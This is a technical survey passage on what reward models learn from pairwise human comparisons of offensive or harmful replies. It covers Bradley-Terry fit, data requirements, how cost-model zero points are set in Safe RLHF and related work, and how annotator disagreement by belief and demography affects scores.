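In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study what the usual training learns from comparisons, without assuming that true scores exist. They show that the Bradley-Terry model can represent the data only if each text can be assigned a positive number h such that the odds of annotators picking A over B always equal h(A)/h(B). The score is then the logarithm of h.

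This condition is hard to check directly, so Pukdee and colleagues describe a way of building data that guarantees it. For each prompt, the more offensive text is drawn from one source and the less offensive text is drawn independently from another. One scale then fits, and a text's score is the logarithm of how many times more common it is in the offensive source than in the inoffensive one. Conversely, they prove that whenever one scale fits a set of preferences, some dataset built from two independent sources would produce the same preferences.

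A developer could create the comparisons with two language models, one prompted to be rude and one to be polite, and always label the rude model's reply as more offensive. The score would then measure which model a reply resembles. If the rude model also writes shorter replies, short replies will score as more offensive, even though the scores fit the comparisons perfectly. Xing makes a similar point about annotators. If they all consistently prefer concise answers, that preference can become part of a single scale without any sign of misfit.

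Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may fit badly when one text in a pair is an edited version of the other. For example, a developer might insert "At your age" into the kind skating reply and record the edited version as more offensive. The two texts are then not independent. Such pairs are still useful because they isolate the words that cause offence. Independence is sufficient for the model to fit but not necessary, so the warning is a reason to check the fit rather than discard the pairs.

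When no scale fits, training finds the closest one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the distances between the annotators' percentages and the model's. The distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Each pair's weight is how often it appears in the data. Changing only the number of comparisons can therefore change the scores, as it does for A, B and C when annotators always split 73, 73 and 60:

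| Comparisons of A with B, and of B with C | Comparisons of A with C | Each fitted gap | Predicted share for A over B, and for B over C | Predicted share for A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 each | none | 0.99 | 73% | 88% |
| 1,000 each | 100 | 0.87 | 70% | 85% |
| 100 each | 100 | 0.46 | 61% | 72% |
| 100 each | 1,000 | 0.24 | 56% | 62% |

The annotators' opinions are the same across the rows, but the gap between A and B shrinks to a quarter of its size. Two teams could give the same annotators the same replies and publish different offensiveness scores, only because one team compared A with C more often.

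More data of the same kind don't remove the misfit. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with artificial data on 16 items, where they knew the true preferences. A single scale fitted the preferences in one version of the data but not in the other, though the best-fitting scores were the same in both. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached those best-fitting scores in both versions. The average error in the predicted percentages fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points where one scale fitted, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points where it didn't.

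### How many comparisons it takes

The number of comparisons needed to order two texts depends heavily on how close they are. If 73 per cent of annotators would pick A over B, asking 11 of them and taking the majority gives the right order about 95 per cent of the time. If only 55 per cent would pick A, the same accuracy takes about 270 annotators. When the gap between two texts is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to tell which is worse, and Xing proves that no method can avoid this.

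Pukdee and colleagues call the gap between two true scores the margin. In another experiment on artificial data, they kept the order of the items fixed but spread the scores out evenly, so that no two were very close. A network trained on these scores ordered the items more accurately, especially when it had few comparisons to learn from.

Comparisons between texts that are far apart are less useful for measuring the size of the gap. Each answer gives information about the gap in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of that answer. This is 0.25 for an even split, 0.20 at 73 per cent and only 0.01 at 99 per cent. If judges rate a slur as more offensive than a recipe 99 per cent of the time, about 25 of those comparisons give as much information as one between two equally rude replies. A dataset for measuring gaps therefore needs a chain of closer pairs from the mildest texts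 to the worst, though a dataset for ranking can include plenty of obvious pairs.

The comparisons also have to link every text to every other, either directly or through other texts. Suppose annotators compare skating replies with each other and vicious insults with each other, but never a skating reply with an insult. If each text has its own score in a table, adding 10 to the score of every skating reply would leave the loss unchanged but put the mildest remark above a slur. Comparing skating replies with insults would rule out that shift, but nearly every annotator would pick the insult, so the answers would show little about the size of the gap. To measure the gap, annotators also need to compare both groups with texts that fall in between, such as crude jokes.

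A network can connect the groups through features that their texts share, so Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity more generally. Connectivity is low if two possible scoring functions disagree widely about the texts the developer cares about but hardly at all about the pairs that annotators compared, because the developer then can't use the comparisons to choose between them. In their artificial data, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing pairs to increase connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

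When people compare only replies to the same prompt, their comparisons contain no direct evidence about whether a reply to the skater is more offensive than a reply about roast lamb. As *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, adding a constant to the score of every reply to one prompt changes none of the network's predictions for these comparisons. Anything the network learns about how replies to different prompts compare comes from similarities between the texts.

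Sun and colleagues suggest comparing replies to different prompts. They show that, under fairly mild assumptions, these replies differ more in score on average than replies to the same prompt, so annotators get more of the comparisons right. In their model, annotators order about 67 per cent of pairs correctly with a typical spread of scores within one prompt, and about 78 per cent if the spread doubles. This assumes that judging across prompts is no harder than judging within one. For offensiveness it may well be harder, because the annotator has to weigh a dig at a skater's age against a crude joke in a recipe, each aimed at a different person.

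Pukdee and colleagues also tested connectivity on real data. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests to chatbots.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity to the test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (from Bai and colleagues) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
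| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, and Pukdee and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of models trained on them to poor coverage of general requests. That fits the theory, but four datasets are too few to establish it, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of the connectivity. The test's correct answers also came from another reward model, which judges general quality. A model trained to spot harmful replies would do worse on such a test even with perfect coverage, because it has learned a different attribute.

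### Guarantees and coverage

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves how quickly the error shrinks in a simpler case, where the true score is a weighted sum of d known features. In practice, these features would be the numbers a language model produces just before its final layer. With n comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model, the error in the fitted weights is at most about a constant times √(d/n), so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this bound.

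An error in a feature's weight counts toward this bound only to the extent that the compared texts differ in that feature. If no pair in the data contains one reply that mentions the reader's age and one that doesn't, the weight on mentioning age could be badly wrong and the bound would still hold. The constant in the bound also grows roughly exponentially with the range of possible scores, because when two scores are far apart, the answer is nearly certain and carries little information.

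Some developers ask annotators to rank several replies at once and then split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four replies gives six comparisons. Zhu and colleagues show that this works, even though the pairs from one ranking aren't independent. With enough rankings, fitting each ranking as a whole uses the same data more efficiently.

Real reward models are usually deep networks, for which the guarantees are much weaker. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that the true score is a smooth function of its inputs. If there are ten inputs and the score changes at most in proportion to a small change in any of them, halving the paper's bound on the squared error takes 4,096 times as many comparisons, ignoring logarithmic terms. In Zhu and colleagues' linear case, it takes twice as many. An embedding supplies hundreds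 or thousands of inputs, which makes the bound weaker still. Networks trained on a few tens of thousands of comparisons do far better than this, presumably because a language model's embedding already contains much of what matters, but the theory doesn't explain how much better they should do on any particular kind of text.

Luo and colleagues also prove that the guarantee improves when most comparisons have a clear winner. In a simulation, they replaced a growing share of clear comparisons with ones whose winner was nearly random, and the trained network chose worse options. They suggest that developers may need to filter out ambiguous comparisons. For offensiveness, this could do harm, because people may split evenly over two condescending replies that are about equally offensive, whereas the simulation made ambiguous what should have been clear. Removing such pairs would leave a dataset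 of extremes, such as slurs and recipes, with little data for scoring the skating replies in between.

Good average accuracy is also not enough when a developer uses the score to choose outputs. A reply unlike anything in the data may get a score that is too high or too low, and choosing the reply with the lowest offensiveness score favours replies whose scores are too low. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with only four possible outputs in which choosing by the fitted score loses at least 0.1 points of true reward on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. This happens because nearly all the extra comparisons may be between pairs that the data already cover well.

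Zhu and colleagues propose a pessimistic remedy, in which the developer works out the range of scoring functions reasonably consistent with the comparisons, then chooses outputs by the worst case within that range. The developer therefore prefers a familiar reply that is almost certainly polite to a strange one with a low offensiveness score but a wide range of possible scores. In the same four-output case, the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The method is hard to apply exactly to a neural network, but they suggest that keeping the trained policy close to the original one serves a similar purpose.

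Even the pessimistic method needs the comparisons to cover the replies that the best policy would give. Bai and colleagues' hostile conversations contain few graceful answers, so a developer who applied the method to them would have little evidence for choosing a graceful answer.

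## Where the line between offensive and inoffensive comes from

If a reward model gives the condescending skating reply an offensiveness score of 2, a developer can't tell from that score alone whether the reply is offensive, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. The table shows two possible sets of scores for four replies, two to the skater and two to a man who asked how to roast lamb. Annotators compared only replies to the same prompt.

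| Reply | One set of scores | Another set |
|---|---|---|
| Skating, condescending | 2 | −1 |
| Skating, kind | 0 | −3 |
| Lamb, "Even you can't ruin this" | 1 | 1 |
| Lamb, polite | −1 | −1 |

In both sets, the two replies to each prompt are 2 points apart, so both sets predict that 88 per cent of annotators will pick the ruder reply, and both have the same loss. Yet the condescending skating reply scores above the joke about lamb in the first set and below it in the second. The sets differ only by a constant added to the scores of both skating replies, and no number of comparisons within prompts can determine such constants.

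A network can't set these constants as freely as a table can, because it uses the same weights to score every prompt. But training doesn't correct a wrong constant.

The constants don't affect the choice among replies to one prompt. They also don't affect a comparison of two chatbots on the same prompts, because each prompt's constant enters both averages and cancels out. But a developer who wants to withhold every offensive reply, or count how many a chatbot produces, has to choose a cutoff score between offensive and inoffensive replies.

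Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, trained a cost model, which is a reward model whose score rises with harmfulness. They trained it on comparisons alone, so its scale has no fixed zero. They then scored a chatbot's replies to prompts held back from its training, and accepted the chatbot only if an upper bound on its average cost fell below a threshold such as 0. This test was meant to guarantee a less than 10 per cent chance of accepting a chatbot whose average cost was too high, and in 30 trials they never accepted one.

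Adding 5 to every cost could make an accepted chatbot fail, even though the cost model would predict annotators' choices exactly as before. So even if the statistics are sound, the guarantee concerns only the average cost, and annotators' comparisons can't show that a cost below 0 means "harmless". The comparison between training methods is more reliable because the same cost model scored both, and shifting the scale would have shifted both averages equally. In a single trial with five thresholds from 0 down to −12, the paper's method met all five, while an older one missed the two lowest.

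### Ways to fix the zero

Annotators could compare replies to different prompts, as Sun and colleagues suggest for other reasons. If these comparisons link all the prompts, the separate constants reduce to one for the whole scale, and a text that scores 2 is more offensive than a text that scores 1, even if they answer different prompts. The scores still don't determine where offensiveness begins, because the same scores could fit a collection in which every text is polite or one in which every text is vile.

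An anchor text can supply the line between offensive and inoffensive. The developer picks a text that people consider borderline, has annotators compare it with other texts, and subtracts its score from every text's score. A positive score then means that most annotators would judge the text more offensive than the anchor. Critics can read the anchor and object to it, which they can't do with a bare number. Any error in the anchor's score moves the line for every text, so several anchors are safer than one. Doubtful cases are also expensive to settle because they lie close to the anchor, and close pairs need many annotators.

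The developer can also ask annotators a yes/no question, such as "Is this reply offensive?", and choose the cut-off score that best separates the yeses from the noes. This may fail if the network has already been trained on comparisons within prompts. Suppose annotators call the joke about lamb offensive but not the condescending skating reply. With the first set of scores in the table, the cut-off would have to be both below 1 and above 2, which is impossible. Using the yes/no labels during training avoids this problem because the network can then learn the constants as well as the differences.

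### The cost model in Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, divided harmfulness into 14 categories. Offensive language came under one of them, and others covered harms such as privacy violations and drug abuse. Annotators labelled a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked replies to the same prompt twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness.

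Like Bai and colleagues, Dai and colleagues had annotators judge harm and helpfulness separately, so that they didn't have to weigh one against the other. Agreement between annotators was 66.5 per cent on safety and 69.0 per cent on helpfulness, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave one overall preference.

The researchers largely set the line between safe and unsafe. They hired only annotators whose labels matched at least 90 per cent of the researchers' answer key, and accepted a batch of work only if they agreed with at least 90 per cent of a sample from it. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, this is prescriptive annotation.

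Dai and colleagues trained one network to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. Write C(A) for the cost of reply A. If an annotator judged A more harmful than B, the comparison adds

−log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(l(A) × C(A)) − log σ(l(B) × C(B))

to the loss, where l is +1 for a reply with the label "harmful" and −1 for one with the label "safe". The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two are large when a safe reply has a cost well above zero, or a harmful one a cost well below it.

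Suppose annotators call both skating replies safe but judge the condescending one worse, and the model currently gives them costs of 1.2 and 0.4. The ranking is right, but both replies are on the wrong side of zero. Lowering both costs by 2 leaves the ranking term unchanged and cuts the total from 2.75 to 0.93:

| Part of the loss | Costs of 1.2 and 0.4 | Costs of −0.8 and −1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 0.371 | 0.371 |
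| Label of the condescending reply | 1.463 | 0.371 |
| Label of the kind reply | 0.913 | 0.184 |
| Total | 2.747 | 0.926 |

Dai and colleagues explain the label terms as comparisons with an imagined borderline reply whose cost is zero. Labeling reply A harmful counts as judging it worse than the imagined reply, a judgment with probability σ(C(A) − 0). The labels therefore replace a written anchor text. Each prompt has its own imagined reply, so the labels also fix each prompt's constant if annotators draw the line in the same place for every prompt.

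A label shows which side of the line a reply is on, but not how far it is from the line. Training on the label "safe" keeps lowering a reply's cost even at −5, though more weakly than at −1. From their second round of training, Dai and colleagues limited this drift by adding 0.01 times the square of each cost to the loss. If a model learned only from comparisons, the same penalty would center its scores on zero, because the penalty is smallest when they average zero. Zero would then mark the average training text, however polite or vile that was, so it wouldn't be a useful dividing line.

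On test data from the three rounds, the cost model ranked 74 to 76 per cent of pairs as the annotators had. It put 96 per cent of replies on the right side of zero in the first round, 85 per cent in the second and 86 per cent in the third. The drop may have come from harder prompts, since in the second round the researchers began writing their own prompts to provoke harmful replies.

### Training with a limit on harm

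Dai and colleagues used the two models to train Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. They wanted its replies to be as helpful as possible while keeping each one's cost at zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that limit for every reply, so they limited the average cost instead. The reward was roughly the helpfulness score minus a weight times the cost. The weight rose while the average cost was above the limit and fell while it was below.

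This method depends on where zero is because it sets a limit on cost. Adding 5 to every cost makes the chatbot look too harmful and drives the weight up, whereas with a fixed weight it lowers every reward by the same amount and the same replies remain the best. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme ones improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and the moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable weight, with GPT-4 as the judge.

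A limit on the average cost can still allow a few terrible replies. Nineteen replies with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.45, which is within a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues tightened the limit to −3 for the second and third rounds, which leaves less room for such replies but doesn't rule them out.

After three rounds, annotators called 2.45 per cent of the chatbot's replies harmful, down from 53.08 per cent for the original. Refusing questions would also lower this figure, but human judges found the final chatbot more helpful than the original. Each round also included fresh comparisons and new prompts, so the improvement doesn't show how much the label terms contributed. Harmlessness improved much less in a narrower experiment that used the output of a safe/harmful classifier as the cost. Comparisons probably help because they distinguish between replies on the same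 side of the line, so the chatbot can learn to prefer the less harmful of two harmful replies.

### Can comparisons push a harmless reply over the line?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) that the ranking term undermines the labels. When annotators compare two harmless replies, training still pushes one of the costs up. Five replies give ten comparisons but only five labels, and the imbalance grows with the number of replies. A harmless reply's cost could then end up above zero just because annotators found another reply even milder. Pandit and colleagues therefore train their cost model on yes/no labels alone.

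In their worked example, the milder of two safe replies has a fixed cost of −0.9. If the kind skating reply is the milder one, and there are two comparisons for every label, the loss is lowest when the condescending reply has a cost of about 0.1, just over the line into offensive. The arithmetic is right, but the example doesn't use the loss in *Safe RLHF*, which includes both replies' labels with every comparison. If a reply appears in four comparisons, its label counts four times, so extra comparisons can't outweigh it.

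With one label per comparison, the pushes on the condescending reply balance when its cost is half the kind reply's, which is −0.45. More generally, when a safe reply has a cost of zero, its label pushes that cost down with strength 0.5. A comparison with a milder reply pushes it up with strength below 0.5 if the milder reply's cost is below zero.

The example also depends on holding the kind reply's cost at −0.9, but in training, that reply's label and the comparison both push its cost down. Even with two comparisons per label, the condescending reply's cost drops back below zero once the kind reply's cost falls below −1.1. A second example is meant to show that the loss penalizes a correct ranking, but it puts the safe reply in the position that *Safe RLHF* gives to the more harmful one. With the replies in the right order, the loss is only about 0.44.

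The objection does apply to a developer who compares each reply many times but counts its label once. It could also apply, less strongly, to real networks, because raising the cost of one harmless reply also raises the costs of similarly worded replies and might push some of them across the line.

Pandit and colleagues also tested a Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 replies from the Safe RLHF test data. It flagged all 534 harmful replies, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was 58 per cent, far below the 85 to 96 per cent that Dai and colleagues reported. The two results are hard to reconcile if they come from the same model and cut-off, but Pandit and colleagues don't specify which model or cut-off they used for this test. A cut-off that was too low would produce the same pattern even if the model generally gave harmful replies higher costs than safe ones.

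Their own cost model, trained on the same data, got 970 of the 1,000 right. But it started from a chatbot that already had safety training, while Dai and colleagues started from a plain language model. In their experiments on training chatbots, replacing only the cost model raised the share of safe replies on their own prompts from 64.0 to 75.3 per cent. Replacing only the training objective raised it to 70.3 per cent, and replacing both raised it to 93.6 per cent. The new cost model in these experiments had a different starting network, training data and loss, so any of these could explain its advantage.

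A fair test would train the same network on the same data with and without the ranking term. The classifier experiment by Dai and colleagues comes closer to this, and its results support keeping the comparisons. On present evidence, the objection is a good reason for developers to check how many harmless replies score above zero, but not to give up comparisons.

### More than one line

Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that yes/no labels don't capture degrees of harm. The *PKU-SafeRLHF* dataset (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) has safety labels for 265,000 question-and-answer pairs and grades the harmful ones as minor, moderate or severe. Minor harm is brief and needs no outside help, while severe harm is widespread and lasting. A developer could use these grades to draw different lines for different apps, withholding severely harmful answers everywhere and answers with minor harm only in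 an app for children.

The mildest grade of harm, minor, was the hardest to predict. A classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on the data separated safe from harmful pairs with 93 per cent accuracy. It recognised 85 per cent of the moderate cases but only 47 per cent of the minor ones, and only about half of the pairs it graded as minor were in fact minor. The condescending skating reply would be a minor case at most.

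The best place for a line also depends on which mistakes matter more. If σ(cost) is the probability that annotators would call a reply harmful, a cost of zero means even odds. A developer who thinks letting an insult through is nine times as bad as withholding a harmless reply should withhold any reply whose probability of being called harmful is above 10 per cent, which means a cost above −2.2. But the ranking term in *Safe RLHF* can pull costs away from the values that best match the labels, so these probabilities may be wrong. Before using such a cut-off, the developer should collect new labels for replies with costs near −2.2 and check whether annotators call about one in ten of them harmful.

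## Whose judgements the score represents

If 60 out of 100 annotators call reply A more offensive than reply B, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a slightly higher offensiveness score, whether the other 40 made a mistake or really find B more offensive. These cases need different remedies, because hiring more annotators averages out random mistakes but doesn't remove real disagreement.

### Telling error from difference

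One way to find errors is to look for careless work. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 123 people in the United States each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. Safety covered misinformation and political bias as well as hateful content. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same rating.

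The other 104 still often disagreed with each other. Their majority verdict also differed from a safety expert's on 34 per cent of the conversations. In most of these cases, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. Random mistakes rarely change the majority verdict of 104 people, so much of this gap probably comes from different standards. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate sincere disagreement from error. For example, someone who rates every conversation safe may be clicking carelessly or see no harm in any of them.

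Another clue is where annotators disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that annotators disagreed on 48.7 per cent of 15,383 social media posts from the HateXplain dataset. Of 950 disputed posts in the test data, 405 divided annotators only over whether to call them "hate speech" or merely "offensive". The paper attributes this to annotators' different thresholds for severity. That is plausible, but errors would also collect at this boundary, because close calls are the easiest to get wrong.

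Asking annotators about themselves gives better evidence of why they disagree. Careless mistakes shouldn't depend on a person's opinion of free speech, so if ratings vary with such opinions, the disagreement isn't just carelessness.

### Beliefs, countries and demographic groups

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive 15 posts were. Five contained swearing, five were in African American English, and five were prejudiced against Black people without using slurs, such as "Where is white history month?" The annotators then filled in questionnaires about their beliefs.

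For the prejudiced posts, the researchers correlated each person's average rating with their answers:

| Belief or identity | Correlation with rating the prejudiced posts offensive |
|---|---|
| Denying racial inequality or resenting minorities | −0.51 |
| Thinking that hate speech does harm | 0.45 |
| Thinking that offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.39 |
| Being conservative rather than liberal | −0.37 |

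Some of this is unsurprising, because people who agree with a post are unlikely to find it offensive. Race mattered less than these beliefs did. Black annotators rated the prejudiced posts 3.85 out of 5 on average, and white annotators rated them 3.59.

More conservative annotators rated the prejudiced posts as less offensive but the posts in African American English as more offensive, so no single correction for leniency could make their ratings match those of liberals. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. People with stronger racist beliefs again rated prejudiced posts as less offensive.

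Sap and colleagues also tested Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. Its scores for prejudiced posts were closer to the ratings of people with stronger racist beliefs. A developer who uses such a score adopts one group's view of those posts, perhaps without knowing it.

Ratings also vary with the rater's country. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. Each person rated about 40 English comments on a scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The ratings from China, Brazil and Egypt differed significantly from the rest. Regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, gender identity or sexual orientation.

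The paper lists comments on which the regions split four against four. One complained about transgender athletes, and most raters found it offensive in North America but not in Western Europe. Such examples are weak evidence that the regions differ, since some comments had only three ratings from each region. If half the people in every region found a comment offensive, samples of three would still produce a four-four split about 27 per cent of the time.

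People within a region also disagreed nearly as much as people from different regions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within a region and from 0.09 to 0.11 between one region and the others. Half the comments were chosen because people were likely to disagree about them, which lowers all these figures.

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in DICES, D3CODE and a third dataset. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2 per cent of the variation in people's answers about the same text. Two annotators gave the same answer 63 to 71 per cent of the time, and belonging to the same group changed that by at most 3.1 percentage points.

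They also tested whether language models predict annotators' answers better when told each annotator's demographic profile. The profiles barely helped the models predict one person's answer. But when the researchers averaged the predictions over all of a text's annotators, the profiles reduced the squared error of models without extra training from 0.191 to as little as 0.128. Averaging helps because it cancels out personal quirks but preserves small differences between groups.

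A developer can expect a different mix of annotators to give a different average score, but can't assume that one older woman's judgements represent those of older women in general, because most of the variation is between individuals. This variation includes both slips and personal taste, and a developer can't tell them apart with only one answer from each person. Asking the same people again a week later would help, because slips are less likely to recur.

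### When a minority is badly offended

Suppose reply A swears at the skater, and reply B makes a joke about dementia. Annotators rate how offensive each reply is from 1 to 10. Sixty per cent give A a 3 and B a 2, because they slightly dislike swearing and barely notice the joke. The other 40 per cent, many of whom have cared for a parent with dementia, give A a 1 and B a 9.

If these annotators compare the replies instead, 60 per cent pick A as more offensive, and the Bradley-Terry model gives A a score about 0.41 higher than B's. But the average rating is 2.2 for A and 4.8 for B. A developer who uses the comparisons to choose the less offensive reply would send the skater B, the joke about dementia.

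Comparisons give this result because they don't record how strongly anyone feels. If the 40 per cent had given B a 2 instead of a 9, B's average would be 2.0, below A's, yet everyone would still have picked the same reply. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when people differ in ways the data don't record, no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

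However, an average of 4.8 exaggerates the offence if the 40 per cent simply use the top of the scale more freely than other people. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences can be dangerous. A small group could get any criticism of itself suppressed by rating it 10.

### The Borda count

When there are only two replies, the one that most annotators prefer gets the higher score, but adding other replies to the comparison can reverse that order. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if annotators compare every pair equally often, Bradley-Terry scores rank replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often voters prefer them to each of the others, on average. This happens because training adjusts the scores until they predict the total number of times annotators picked each reply.

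Add a third reply, C, which makes a milder joke about forgetfulness, and have 100 annotators compare each pair:

| Reply | Rating from the 60% | Rating from the 40% | Average rating | Times picked, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, swearing | 3 | 1 | 2.2 | 120 |
| B, dementia joke | 2 | 9 | 4.8 | 140 |
| C, milder joke | 1 | 5 | 2.6 | 40 |

Sixty annotators still pick A over B, and 60 pick A over C, but all 100 pick B over C. B is now picked most often, and the Bradley-Terry model scores it about 0.3 higher than A. The model predicts that 58 per cent of annotators would call B worse than A, when only 40 per cent did. The order has reversed because the developer added reply C, although no annotator has changed their opinion of A or B.

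Here the extra reply helped the minority. The 40 per cent put C between A and B, so their comparisons now contain some evidence of how far apart they think A and B are. But C is a little worse than A on average, and its score is far lower. The outcome depends on which other texts are in the data, and developers rarely choose those texts with this in mind.

The Borda count also rewards dishonest answers. If the 60 per cent want A to have the highest score, they can falsely claim that C is worse than B. The totals then become 120 for A, 80 for B and 100 for C. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but an organised group might if a chatbot learned from its users' votes.

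Siththaranjan and colleagues identify conditions under which the scores rank texts in the same order as the averages. The main one is that people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every text. This may be roughly true when people disagree only because they make random mistakes. It is false for the swearing and the dementia joke, and the ratings Sap and colleagues collected suggest that it often fails for real posts too.

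### Modelling the annotators

One alternative is to correct for how easily each annotator takes offence. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, did this for hate speech. Their 11,143 annotators answered ten questions about each comment, choosing from ordered labels. The model is

log odds of the next label up = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − threshold of the annotator − difficulty of that label.

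An annotator with a high threshold needs a more hateful comment before choosing a stronger label. If two people have different thresholds, the model predicts that they will label the same comment differently. Kennedy and colleagues therefore care more about whether each person is consistent than about whether people agree. To estimate the thresholds, they had to link the annotators through shared comments, so each person's 26 comments included six from a common reference set.

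This correction works well for ratings but does nothing for comparisons, because an annotator's threshold lowers both texts' ratings equally and cancels when the same person compares them. It also assumes that people differ only in strictness. Annotators who disagree with most people about which of two texts is worse don't fit the model, and the fit statistics that Kennedy and colleagues used to remove poor work may remove these people too.

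A developer can instead model each annotator separately. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) describes fitting one Bradley-Terry reward model per user, which preserves every difference between users but requires enough comparisons from each user to fit a model. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) need less data from each annotator because they train one network on everybody's ratings, along with information about who gave each rating. The network predicts how each annotator would rate the toxicity of a new comment. The developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six men and six women. The program draws many such juries from the annotators, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages.

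The predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone. When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, they gave non-white people 2.9 times as many seats as the original dataset implied. Their choices changed 14 per cent of the program's decisions about which comments were toxic. This is evidence that the jury's make-up matters, though it doesn't show that the new decisions were better.

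The developer has to choose how to combine the jurors' judgements as well as who sits on the jury. If twelve jurors vote on whether the swearing or the dementia joke is worse, the joke comes out worse only when at least seven of them belong to the group that it badly offends. If the program averages their ratings instead, two are enough. The method also depends on whose ratings were collected. A network that has learned from three members of a group can fill several seats with predictions of their ratings, but it can't supply the views of members who never took part.

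### Keeping the disagreement in the score

A reward model can also produce a range of scores for each text. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a network to give each text a mean μ and a spread σ, and then calculate the chance that A beats B as

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ plays the same role as the logistic function but comes from the normal distribution. A large spread marks a text that people probably judge in different ways, so the developer can look at it more closely.

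They tested the idea on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from Bai and colleagues, mixed together without a record of which question the worker had answered, so the disagreement was between two questions rather than two groups of people. Each test prompt was designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, and was paired with one safe reply and one harmful one. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher for 25.1 per cent of these prompts. A model that produced a range for each reply and scored the reply by the bottom of that range did so for 13.4 per cent. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, against 68.2 for the ordinary model.

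For offensiveness, the cautious choice is to use the top of the range as the score. This would protect the people whom the dementia joke badly offends, but it would also let a few very sensitive annotators veto a reply. The spread is also partly guesswork. Comparisons alone don't show how strongly people feel, so estimating the spread requires assuming a shape for the distribution of judgements.

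Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, keep a single score but train it to differ less between two texts when people disagree about them. They replace s(A) − s(B) in the loss with s(A) − s(B) − m, where m is 1 if everyone would pick the same text and 0 if they would split evenly. Asking many people about every pair would be too expensive, so they got ten answers per pair from a language model, Llama-3 70B.

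Three people then estimated how many out of ten users would prefer each reply in 150 test pairs about general quality. For prompts with more than one good answer, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Both the gain and the test were small, and the test relied on people's guesses about other people. The method also counts how many people disagree without measuring how much they care, so a 60–40 split gives m = 0.2 however badly the dementia joke hurts the minority. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their version follows the majority and that artificial answers may misrepresent real users.

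### Steering the score with a stated profile

If people can't agree on one score, the reward model could take a description of the user and predict what that user would prefer. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 165,888 comparisons between artificial replies. The replies differed in values, such as religious or secular, and in style, such as warm or cold. Each user profile contained about 200 statements of values, based on answers to the World Values Survey, and four statements about style.

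With the full profile, the best model chose the right reply about 75 per cent of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99 per cent. Part of that gap arises because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 got right from the relevant statements. Still, the full profile contained all the information the models needed, and they often failed to use it. When a user's values favoured one reply and their preferred style favoured the other, the models usually chose the reply that matched the style. Without a profile, they tended to choose secular replies.

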